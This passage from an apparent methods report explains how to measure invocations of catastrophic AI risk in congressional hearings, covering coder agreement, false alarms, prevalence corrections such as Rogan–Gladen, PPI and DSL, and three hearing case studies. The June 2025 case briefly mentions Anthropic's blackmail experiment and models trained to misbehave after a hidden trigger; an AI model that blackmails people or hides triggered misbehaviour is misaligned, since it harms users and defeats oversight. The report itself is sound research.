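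The scores also fall within a narrow range, mostly from 40 to 65. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, scored 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, whereas Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5. The team argues that commercial models understate a policy's secondary aims. That may be right, but the team acknowledges that embedding models also tend to compress similarity scores. A narrow range would make it hard to choose a threshold that separates bills with a rare frame from bills without it.

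None of the 31 items covers catastrophic risk. In the safety rubric, testing requirements are weighted 25%, and physical and individual safety, which includes mental health, is weighted 10%. A law on therapy chatbots and a law on AI-assisted weapons could therefore get similar scores. A researcher could add an item based on the codebook's definition and test it on the two versions of the RAISE Act. Both versions should score high because both regulate mass-casualty harms. A much lower score for the first would suggest that the score depended on the word "catastrophic".

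## Checking against human coders and correcting for error

Researchers usually test a word list, classifier or language model by comparing its codes with those assigned by human coders. They can also use this comparison to correct an estimate of how common a frame is, even when the automated method makes many mistakes. Both uses depend on how reliably the human coders apply the codebook.

### Two coders and Krippendorff's alpha

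Two people first use the codebook to code a set of practice passages, discuss their disagreements and clarify the rules. They then code a fresh set separately, and the researcher measures how well they agree. If they talked while coding the fresh set, their agreement would partly reflect the conversation.

The usual measure in content analysis is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement that the researcher observes and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha also allows for missing codes, so five students can share the work without all reading every passage. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, the formula becomes:

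α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here d is the number of passages on which the coders disagree, n is the total number of codes (two per passage), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" codes. In an example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers agree on 6 of 10 items. They use "no" 14 times and "yes" 6 times, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

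Raw agreement is even more misleading for a rare frame. Suppose two coders read 1,000 passages and each flags 10:

| Flagged by both | Flagged by only one | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98% | −0.01 |
| 5 | 10 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.90 |

In the first row, the coders never flag the same passage, yet they agree 98% of the time because both say "no" to 980 passages. If neither coder flagged anything, they would agree on every passage, but alpha would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Many researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. By that standard, the coders in the immigration study agreed tolerably well on whether a speech was about immigration (0.76) and poorly on its tone (0.48).

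Because a random set of passages contains few invocations of a rare frame, teams often add likely positives before measuring agreement. Adding them changes alpha even if the coders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose each coder independently recognises 80% of invocations and wrongly flags 1% of other passages. Alpha would be about 0.65 in a sample that is half invocations, but about 0.35 in a random sample. A team should therefore report both alpha and how it chose the passages.

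Two coders can also agree because they miss the same things. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. On a medical crowdsourcing platform, they kept blasts (immature blood cells) at 20% of the unlabelled items and set them at either 20% or 50% of the items on which participants got feedback. They recommend adjusting the share of blasts among the feedback items and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A team coding hearings could similarly mix known warnings into each batch and check how many the coders catch.

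### Mistakes and ambiguous passages

Some disagreements between coders are mistakes. A coder who is tired by the end of Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's opening statement might overlook a sentence about AI escaping human control, and would correct the code on seeing the sentence again. But two coders could still disagree about Representative Zoe Lofgren's phrase "existential risks to the very nature of our society" after rereading both the passage and the rule. According to *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026), disagreement between coders often reflects ambiguity or different readings of the guidelines.

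Returning disputed passages to both coders separates most of the mistakes from the ambiguous cases. A third person, the adjudicator, can then decide the ambiguous cases and add the reasoning to the codebook. But if only the final codes are reported, readers can't see how much the results depend on these decisions. If 100 of 10,000 passages clearly carry the frame and another 30 are ambiguous, prevalence is between 1.0% and 1.3%. If the next year's 10,000 passages include 100 clear cases and 60 ambiguous ones, a strict adjudicator would find no change and a lenient one would find a rise from 1.3% to 1.6%. Reporting prevalence both with and without the ambiguous passages is therefore more informative than reporting only one figure.

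### Rare frames and false alarms

Even if the human coders make no mistakes, a program that seems accurate can greatly overstate how often a rare frame appears. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages about AI invoke catastrophic risk, and that a program flags 90% of those passages (its recall) and leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 90 passages that invoke catastrophic risk and 198 that don't, for a total of 288, nearly three times the true number.

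| | Invocation | Not an invocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The program is right about 98% of passages, but only 31% of its flags are correct. The share it flags, called the apparent prevalence, is 2.9%, almost three times the true prevalence of 1%. False alarms outnumber correct hits because 99% of passages lack the frame, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the passages that contain it.

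This can turn a rise in general AI talk into an apparent rise in warnings. Suppose an earlier year had the same 100 invocations but only 2,000 passages about AI:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Passages about AI | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| True invocations | 100 | 100 |
| Correct hits | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 38 | 198 |
| All flagged passages | 128 | 288 |

The number of flagged passages more than doubles even though legislators issued no more warnings than before. If the total number of speeches stayed the same, the flagged share of all speeches would also more than double. Dividing by the number of passages about AI correctly shows a decline but understates it. The flagged share falls from 6.4% to 2.9%, while the true share falls from 5% to 1%.

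False alarms keep the flagged share of AI passages at about 2% or higher, so real changes look too small. If the true share doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged share would rise only from 2.9% to 3.8%. If legislators instead began using alarming words for ordinary hacking and specificity fell slightly, to 97%, the flagged share would reach 3.9% with no change in the true share. Researchers could not distinguish these two explanations using the machine's codes alone.

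### Drawing the test sample

A test sample has to provide evidence about both the flagged passages and the much more numerous unflagged ones. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that simple random sampling is inefficient here because its estimate, though unbiased, varies a lot from sample to sample when the target is rare. The paper instead proposes dividing the items into groups, or strata, and favouring items within each stratum that are likely to be informative.

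A simpler version divides the 10,000 passages by machine score and samples each stratum at a different rate:

| Stratum | Passages | Hand-coded | Weight | Invocations found | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 288 | 144 | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| Highest-scoring unflagged | 712 | 178 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| All others | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is one divided by a passage's chance of selection, so each hand-coded passage in the last row represents 30 passages. The weighted total is 98 invocations, or 0.98% of the corpus. Without weights, the estimated prevalence would be 7.6% (47 out of 622). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies this principle to an online platform. A risk score makes reviewers more likely to see some items than others, but it is never used as a label, and weighting removes its effect on the estimate.

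In the last row, finding no invocations in 300 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. A 1% rate across the 9,000 passages in that pile would mean 90 missed warnings and a recall of only 48%, although the estimate from the weighted sample is 92%. Lowering the upper limit from 90 missed warnings to 9 would take around 3,000 hand-coded passages, or fewer if they made up a large part of the pile.

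The sample also has to be large enough to measure the program's error rates in each group that the study compares. Suppose each party has 5,000 passages about AI, 50 of which are invocations, and recall is 90% for both. If specificity is 99% for one party and 97% for the other, the program flags about 95 passages from the first and 194 from the second. The second party would appear to invoke AI risk twice as often, and a test that pooled the parties would hide the difference in error rates by reporting a specificity of 98%. Error rates can also differ between years or chambers. Testing every combination of four years, two parties and two chambers would require 16 samples, and at 622 passages each, coders would have to read almost all 10,000 passages. Teams should therefore choose the main comparison first and draw a large enough sample from each group in it.

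A classifier can also miss some kinds of AI risk warning more than others. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained classifiers to find hateful comments about religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their training data. In one experiment, the 50 hateful comments in the starting set all targeted Muslims. When active learning selected the comments with the least certain predictions for labelling, the final classifier found only 2% of the hateful comments about other religious groups. Selecting comments unlike those already labelled raised this to 55%, an improvement that wasn't visible in the overall F1 score.

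For AI risk, reporting recall separately for each route would reveal such gaps if the test sample contained enough examples. Deliberately difficult passages, such as those in the second test in the 33-parliament study, also help find weaknesses, but they can't help estimate prevalence.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a researcher knows how often a program errs, simple algebra can recover the true prevalence. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with medical tests, and *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, warned that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. Apparent prevalence p combines correct hits and false alarms:

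p = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence. Solving for it gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is exactly 1%.

The result is exact because the example assumes the error rates are known. In practice, the researcher has to estimate them from hand-coded passages. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 990 passages without the frame, and the estimate of specificity could easily be anywhere from 97.1% to 98.9%. An estimate of 97.1% would give a prevalence slightly below zero, and 98.9% would give 2%. Errors in recall matter less here. Using 70% instead of 90% would raise the estimated prevalence only from 1% to 1.3%.

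Other studies have had the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a program to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The program wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar (3.2%), so the study set the corrected prevalence to zero whenever the program called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. By that rule, the 2.9% in the running example would become zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected values were negative.

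*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, and a way to divide the hand-coding that makes the interval shorter. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. The calculation should also account for the similarity of passages from the same hearing. The study of AI reviewers dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, and a researcher could resample whole hearings in the same way.

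The correction also assumes that the error rates in the test sample hold for the text being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse Rogan–Gladen error rates in new settings only if those rates stay the same. Suppose a team measured a specificity of 98% on hearings from 2023, but it had fallen to 97% by 2026. If the true prevalence was 1% in both years, the corrected estimates would wrongly show it roughly doubling, to 2.1% in 2026.

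### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips the error rates and directly measures how far the machine's average is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a share as:

estimate = machine share in the large corpus − average of (machine code − human code) in the hand-coded sample

Suppose the machine flags 2.88% of a large corpus. In a random sample of 1,000 passages, it flags 29 and people find 10 invocations, so it overcounts by 1.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 2.88 − 1.9, or about 1%. The 95% confidence interval is:

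estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (machine − human) / n + variance of machine codes / N)

Here n is the number of hand-coded passages and N is the number with only a machine code. When N is very large, the second term almost disappears, and the interval's width depends on how much the difference between machine and human codes varies. If the codes nearly always match, the interval is much narrower than one computed from the hand-coded passages alone.

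The correction requires no assumption about how accurate the machine is. In its basic form, it does require the hand-coded passages to be a random sample of the same population as the rest, and the machine not to have been trained on them. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that PPI's intervals were valid in the paper's tests, whereas an earlier method failed without very strong assumptions.

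Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on data that already had true labels. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 hand-labelled images, compared with 449 when using human labels alone. To detect deforestation in the Amazon, it needed 21 labels instead of 35. The reduction was smaller in a study of gene expression, from 900 labels to 764. Treating the machine's predictions as true labels gave confidence intervals that missed the true value in every application. None of these applications resembles searching for a frame that appears in 1% of passages.

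### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know how a frame varies with party or year as well as how common it is. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning, or DSL, for this purpose. It replaces the code for each passage with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

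Here y is the human code, and g is a prediction of y based on the machine's code and other facts about the passage. R is 1 if a person coded the passage and 0 otherwise, and π is the passage's chance of being hand-coded.

Suppose the prediction g is 0.3 and the passage has a one-in-four chance of selection. If nobody codes the passage, its value stays at 0.3. If a person codes it as an invocation, its value becomes 0.3 + 4 × 0.7, or 3.1. A value of 3.1 isn't meaningful for a single passage, but the average over many samples is correct, because a quarter of 3.1 plus three-quarters of 0.3 is 1. If the person codes it as not an invocation, its value becomes −0.9, and the average is 0. A poor prediction makes the values vary more but doesn't bias their average.

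The researcher then uses the corrected values in an ordinary regression on party, year or chamber. DSL splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no passage's prediction is based on its own human code. Every passage's chance of selection for human coding must be known and above zero, but the chances can differ, so the stratified sample above would qualify. A sample chosen entirely by keyword would not, because passages without the keywords had no chance of selection.

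In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine codes were 90% accurate, but the nominal 95% intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also tested DSL on 10,000 hand-coded bills from Congress, estimating how a sponsor's party, chamber and ideology were related to whether the bill was about the economy. DSL and hand-coding alone both gave valid intervals. When half the bills were about the economy, DSL's typical error was 14% lower than with hand-coding alone, and 31% lower when the language model was also given five examples.

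The team also tried a version in which only 10% of the bills were about the economy. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 68% to 90%, but a program that always answered "no" would also have scored 90%. Even in this version, positives were ten times as common as they would be for a frame with a prevalence of 1%.

DSL also treats the human codes as correct. Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items with two coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. When DSL used the coders' majority label, its 95% intervals for a regression slope never contained the true value. For simple prevalence, they contained it 43% to 82% of the time, depending on the scenario.

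Their remedy is to have an adjudicator decide the correct labels for a random part of the hand-coded sample. The adjudicator sees a larger share of the passages on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, since both may be wrong. The method uses these decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the coders' labels were informative, its typical error was 10–17% lower than if the researchers had used only the adjudicated items. The simulated outcome had a prevalence of about 43%, so a study of catastrophic risk would need many more hand-coded passages for the adjudicator to see enough positives.

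### How much correction helps

A valid correction can still be less precise than ignoring the machine. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the variance of several corrections. Applied to the running example, with 1,000 random hand-coded passages and a very large corpus, their formulas give these approximate 95% margins around a true prevalence of 1%:

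| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded passages alone | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.00 |
| Basic PPI | ±0.89 |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | ±0.53 |

Basic PPI does worse than hand-coding alone because the machine and the people disagree on about 208 passages in every 10,000, while only 100 carry the frame. The correction therefore varies more than the human codes do. The tuned version starts from the human share and gives the machine's codes only as much weight as their accuracy justifies:

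estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share in the corpus − machine share in the sample)

The best weight λ in this example is about 0.31. If the machine's labels carried no information about the human codes, λ would be zero, leaving the hand-coded estimate. The same paper also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using two language models as judges and a tenth of the human choices for correction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27–0.30 wide for tuned PPI and 0.76–0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful in practice.

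As a rule of thumb for planning, Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that tuned PPI reduces the number of hand-coded passages needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between machine and human codes. In the running example that fraction is 27%, so about 730 passages would give the same precision as 1,000 without PPI. Perfect recall would raise the saving only to 33%, but cutting false alarms from 198 to 20 would raise it to 74%. For a rare frame, work on the prompt or classifier should therefore focus mostly on removing false alarms.

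*No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that tuned PPI helps only if the correlation is above a minimum, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. By its rule of thumb, the minimum is about 0.35 with 20 labels, 0.14 with 100 and 0.04 with 1,000. The running example's correlation of 0.52 is above all three, but the rule assumes bell-shaped data, and a sample of 100 passages with a single invocation is far from bell-shaped.

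*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI and DSL on four text collections, using codes from four models. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL had the lowest error on average, but on one collection, about misinformation, it did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every sample size. The team could not find the reason. A study could guard against this by reporting the estimate from expert labels alone beside the corrected one.

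Machine scores can help more if they are used to choose which passages people read. For the 10,000 passages in the earlier example, the stratified sample of 622 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 622 passages chosen at random. This assumes the large low-scoring pile contains only two invocations, which the sample can't establish. Still, stratified sampling with DSL seems the best choice for large parliamentary corpora. It would also limit the damage from LLM hacking, because different models should lead to similar corrected estimates.

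### Validity beyond agreement

Close agreement with human coders shows that a method follows the codebook, but the codebook may not capture the intended concept. Two coders told to mark every use of "existential" would reach an alpha near 1, but both would count Danielle Coffey's remark about the news industry. Statistical correction would then give a precise estimate of how often the word appears, not how often the risk frame does. A simple way to catch this is to have people who did not write the codebook read a selection of coded passages.

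Researchers can also check whether different methods agree. If a dictionary, a classifier and a language model all find that warnings became more common, the finding depends less on any one of them. But similar trends are weak evidence when the methods share a fault. Any two programs with the error rates in the running example would both count more than twice as many warnings in the table's second year as in its first, although the actual number stayed the same. Comparing codes passage by passage is a better test, and reading the passages that only one method flagged often shows which method is wrong.

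Researchers can also test a measure against known events. In the German nuclear study, attention to reactor safety peaked after Chernobyl, as expected. For AI, a natural candidate is May 2023, when scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction that Lord Fairfax later quoted. Invocations should have become more common in the following months. Researchers should write down this prediction before looking at the data, and should test it on the share of AI passages that contain invocations, because talk about AI in general was also growing.

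A good measure should also stay flat when something unrelated happens. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The calls should have increased talk of election deepfakes, but they gave people little reason to talk more about human extinction. If the measure of catastrophic risk jumped at the same time, it would probably be picking up general alarm about AI.

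Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart made the general case for such checks in *Text as Data* (2013), a widely used guide to automatic analysis of political texts. They argue that all quantitative models of language are wrong, though some are useful, and that no method is best for every task. A method's success on one collection of texts is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. In one of their examples, a general list of negative words performs badly on company earnings reports, where "cancer" may be the disease that a firm's products treat.

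They conclude that researchers have to validate a method each time they apply it. For supervised methods, this means comparing the results with fresh hand-coded texts. Topic models have no correct answers to compare with, so researchers have to combine several kinds of evidence, such as readers' judgements and responses to events.

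## Deciding whether a hearing invoked catastrophic risk

Coded passages show how often speakers raise catastrophic risk, but many claims about Congress concern whole hearings, and claims about the same hearing can differ widely. On 25 July 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a press release from the office of the subcommittee's senior Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, says that he asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshoring. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a release from the office of the Democratic chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opens with his warning to "beware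 of what it will do if we don't do something to control it". A forum post, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, says that the hearing focused on existential risk and related topics "a surprising amount".

Each account reflects something that happened, but a coder who relied on Hawley's release would probably reach the opposite verdict from one who relied on the forum post. The post is a selection of quotations, so it can't show what share of the hearing they accounted for. It even leaves out Blumenthal's remark that the dangers are "not just extinction but loss of jobs". To reach a sound verdict, a coder needs the full transcript and a rule for combining its coded passages.

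### Five rules

| Rule | A hearing counts if | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invocation | Anyone raises the risk once | Finding hearings to read, or the first time the subject came up | One stray remark or coding error is enough |
| Minimum number | At least, say, ten turns raise it | Finding sustained discussion | Long hearings pass more easily |
| Share of turns | At least, say, 10% of turns raise it | Comparing hearings of different lengths | A short but serious exchange gets lost in a long hearing |
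| Member invocation | A legislator raises it | Studying what legislators talk about | Wrong speaker labels change the result |
| Exchange | A member takes the risk up and a witness discusses it with them | Finding risks that members pursued | Someone has to read the turns together, and members run out of time |

All five rules depend on the codebook, which counts a dismissal of catastrophic risk as an invocation. A study of alarm would have to apply the rules only to passages that assert the risk.

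### How false alarms build up

Counting any invocation works if people have checked every flagged passage, but it fails with raw machine codes. An average congressional hearing contains nearly 400 paragraphs of 100 words. Suppose nobody mentions catastrophe in a hearing of 400 paragraphs, and a program wrongly flags 1% of such paragraphs. If its errors are independent of each other:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

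This program would mark about 105 of the AI Index's 107 hearings as raising catastrophic risk even if none did. To lower the chance of wrongly marking a hearing to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one in 7,800 paragraphs. For comparison, the language model in the study of AI and work in 33 parliaments wrongly accepted about one in 80 irrelevant speeches in its main test.

Requiring more flags helps, but the right number depends on the length of the hearing:

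| Flags required | Chance of a false verdict, 400 paragraphs | Chance of a false verdict, 800 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 76% | 99% |
| 5 | 37% | 90% |
| 8 | 5% | 55% |

A threshold of eight flags would also miss many hearings that did raise the risk. If the program finds 90% of genuine invocations, a 400-paragraph hearing with six genuine invocations would fall short of eight flags about 19% of the time. A hearing with one would reach eight only about 10% of the time, and most of those flags would be false alarms.

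A threshold based on the share of paragraphs flagged adjusts for length but is unreliable for short hearings. If the threshold is 2%, a single false flag is enough to exceed it in a hearing of 40 paragraphs, and the chance of at least one is 33%. Errors tend to cluster because a phrase that is wrongly flagged once may recur in the same hearing. With clustering, fewer hearings are likely to contain false flags, but a few are more likely to exceed a high threshold because of them.

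Correcting the estimated prevalence can fix the average across many hearings, but it can't identify which hearings the false flags came from. The simplest solution is for people to read every flagged passage. The 107 hearings would produce about 430 false flags, which would take less than four hours to read at 30 seconds each. After that check, a hearing can again be counted if it contains any invocation, and this rule works well even when the program misses some passages. If a hearing contains three invocations, a program with 90% recall and independent errors would miss all three only once in 1,000 times.

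### July 2023: a panel that warned

The counts for this hearing and the next come from a single coder, who hand-coded the transcripts for this comparison. They include spoken turns of at least 20 words, but not procedure or prepared statements. A turn split by an exhibit or an interruption counts as one. Each hearing has about 105 such turns.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of the July 2023 hearing, contains 11 speaking turns that clearly raise catastrophic risk, including four opening statements. Blumenthal mentioned human extinction, and Amodei warned that AI could enable "large-scale biological attacks" within two to three years. Bengio listed loss of control of superhuman AI, and Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control.

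The subject then hardly came up for most of the first round of questions. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, and Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. Senator Amy Klobuchar raised scam calls that imitate a grandchild's voice, and Senator Marsha Blackburn said that the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a country music playlist on Spotify 13 times to get a song by a woman.

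Catastrophic risk came up again when Blumenthal began his second round of questions, and the discussion that followed easily passes the exchange rule. He said that superhuman AI might "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", and asked whether countermeasures were within human reach. Amodei replied that measuring the danger was critical, because any regulation would otherwise be a rubber stamp. Bengio estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but not remove the risk. Russell compared AI with nuclear power, where the accepted frequency of a major core accident had fallen from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million.

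The other three clear invocations are Blumenthal's question about systems that "may get out of control", Bengio's warning that openly released models could help people make bioweapons, and Amodei's closing call for tests of biological risks and autonomous replication. Of the 11 turns, eight came from witnesses and three from Blumenthal. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, the only other senators who spoke, never raised the risk.

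Two senators made remarks that a program could easily mistake for references to catastrophic risk. Hawley described a "dystopia" and a "true nightmare", but he meant a world in which a few corporations control AI. Klobuchar mentioned "some kind of a nuclear explosion", but as an example of what a deepfake could falsely show. Wrongly flagging just one of these remarks would double the number of senators who appeared to raise catastrophic risk.

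### June 2025: a hearing about China

Most of the June 2025 House hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* was about geopolitics, as its title suggests, but six turns in the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript clearly raise catastrophic risk. Three of them are the opening statements by Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, Mark Beall and Jack Clark. Clark's counts because he said that AI systems that improve at science also become good at its dangerous parts, and gave biological weapons as his example.

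The other three come near the end. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether such a failure anywhere could create an "independent AGI or ASI actor". She ran out of time and asked for written answers. The transcript has only a bracketed note in place of the answers, so her question doesn't pass the exchange rule. It could pass if a later version includes them.

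Representative Nathaniel Moran asked what "red line" China must not cross. Beall said it was an AI that could "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. "I absolutely agree," Moran said. This narrowly passes the exchange rule. Moran went on to say that America had to win the race, so he may have been agreeing mainly that it was important to stay ahead of China.

Another exchange sounds more dramatic but doesn't qualify. Representative Neal Dunn told Clark he found Anthropic's blackmail experiment disturbing and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, and then explained how hard it is to detect a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." He had clearly taken up a risk from AI, but the harm he described was a computer misusing his banking data.

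The member rule also depends on the transcript's speaker labels, and one is plainly wrong. Representative Dusty Johnson asked Beall about the location of data centers, but the transcript puts the answer, which begins "Yes, sir", under Johnson's name. If that answer had been about losing control of AI, a program would have wrongly recorded that a member invoked catastrophic risk.

### March 2026: a hearing about applications

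On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) lists witnesses from a radiology AI company, the industrial software maker Siemens, a robotics company and the Brookings Institution. The chair, Senator Ted Budd, wanted to hear from people using AI "in the real world" and helping America stay ahead of China.

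Accounts of the hearing don't mention anyone raising catastrophic risk. Nimitz Tech's *Less Hype, More Help* (2026) describes AI as a tool to augment human work, for example by helping radiologists and planning production. A short policy summary from PALTmed (2026) adds that the witnesses stressed oversight and preparing workers for change. The press release from Senator Ted Budd's office, *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (2026), is also about the workforce, health care and industry.

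The closest thing to a catastrophic-risk frame is in Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). The journalist writes that the hearing moved the debate away from "doomsday scenarios", but the speakers quoted don't use those terms. They talk about Chinese robots that send data to remote servers, for example, or say that AI won't replace physicians. A program that coded the article would therefore detect the journalist's frame. The word "hype" in the hearing's title is ambiguous, since it can mean exaggerated promises or exaggerated fears.

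These accounts are good evidence that catastrophe was not a main theme, but they can't rule out a single remark about it. Hawley's release on the July 2023 hearing shows that a summary can omit the subject. The verdicts for March 2026 are provisional until someone codes a full transcript or the recording.

### How the rule changes the verdict

| Measure or rule | July 2023 | June 2025 | March 2026, from summaries |
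|---|---|---|---|
| Clear invocations (hand count) | 11 of about 105 turns | 6 of about 105 turns | None reported |
| Members who raised the risk (hand count) | 1 of 4 who spoke | 3 of 14 who spoke | None reported |
| Any invocation | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| At least 10 turns | Yes | No | Probably no |
| At least 5% of turns | Yes | Yes | Probably no |
| At least 10% of turns | Yes, barely | No | Probably no |
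| Invocation by a member | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Invocation by two or more members | No | Yes | Probably no |
| Exchange | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Probably no |

The July 2023 hearing has nearly twice as many turns that invoke catastrophic risk, but the June 2025 House hearing has three times as many members who raised it. A researcher could truthfully say that either hearing showed more concern about catastrophe. Counting turns is better for measuring how much the public record contains about the risk, while counting members is better for measuring how widely the concern had spread in Congress. However, the House hearing also gave more members a chance to speak.

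The coding of borderline passages can also change the result. Six more turns in the June 2025 hearing might count under a looser reading. In one, Representative Seth Moulton quoted his own warning that autonomous weapons could become the most dangerous weapons ever seen. In another, Beall feared that AI would make people unemployable and that this would lead to "the gulag". Including all six would raise the share from about 6% to 11% and reverse the verdict under the 10% rule. A similarly loose reading of the July 2023 hearing would add nine turns and raise its share from about 10% to 19%, but Blumenthal would still be the only senator whose turns counted.

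If Budd had once dismissed fears of human extinction as a distraction, the March 2026 hearing would have passed both the any-invocation rule and the member rule. It would then have had the same verdict under those rules as the July 2023 hearing, even though the senators wanted opposite things from the discussion. A dataset of hearings should therefore record the main stance beside each verdict.

For most studies of legislators, the exchange rule seems the best basis for a yes-or-no verdict, provided that people check each exchange. It excludes stray remarks and warnings that nobody took up. If researchers also publish the number of invocations and the number of members alongside the verdict, others can apply a different rule.

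### Three themes in 15 hours of testimony

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach studied six hearings that the same Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped statements, usually about three transcript lines long, into themes and wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI behind them. She wanted to see how the technology industry shapes what senators believe about AI and about their own role in governing it.

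Leach found three such understandings, which industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- AI is inevitable, so trying to stop or slow it is pointless.
- American AI promotes American values, so the country has to lead.

None of these is a risk frame, but each affects how people weigh risks. Leach argues that promises of enormous future benefits make present harms, such as automated scams and environmental damage, seem worth accepting. She also found that senators tended to drop witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

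A count of invocations would record Blumenthal's fear of superhuman AI but miss his statement, later in the same hearing, that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen. Leach connects the two, arguing that the belief that AI development is inevitable leads senators to rule out measures their own fears might justify.

She overstates this when she says Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. In the same hearing he proposed licences for companies that develop high-risk AI, outside audits and an agency with real enforcement power. Amodei, whom she classifies as industry, told the senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. His testimony is hard to reconcile with her general picture of an industry asking for permissive rules.

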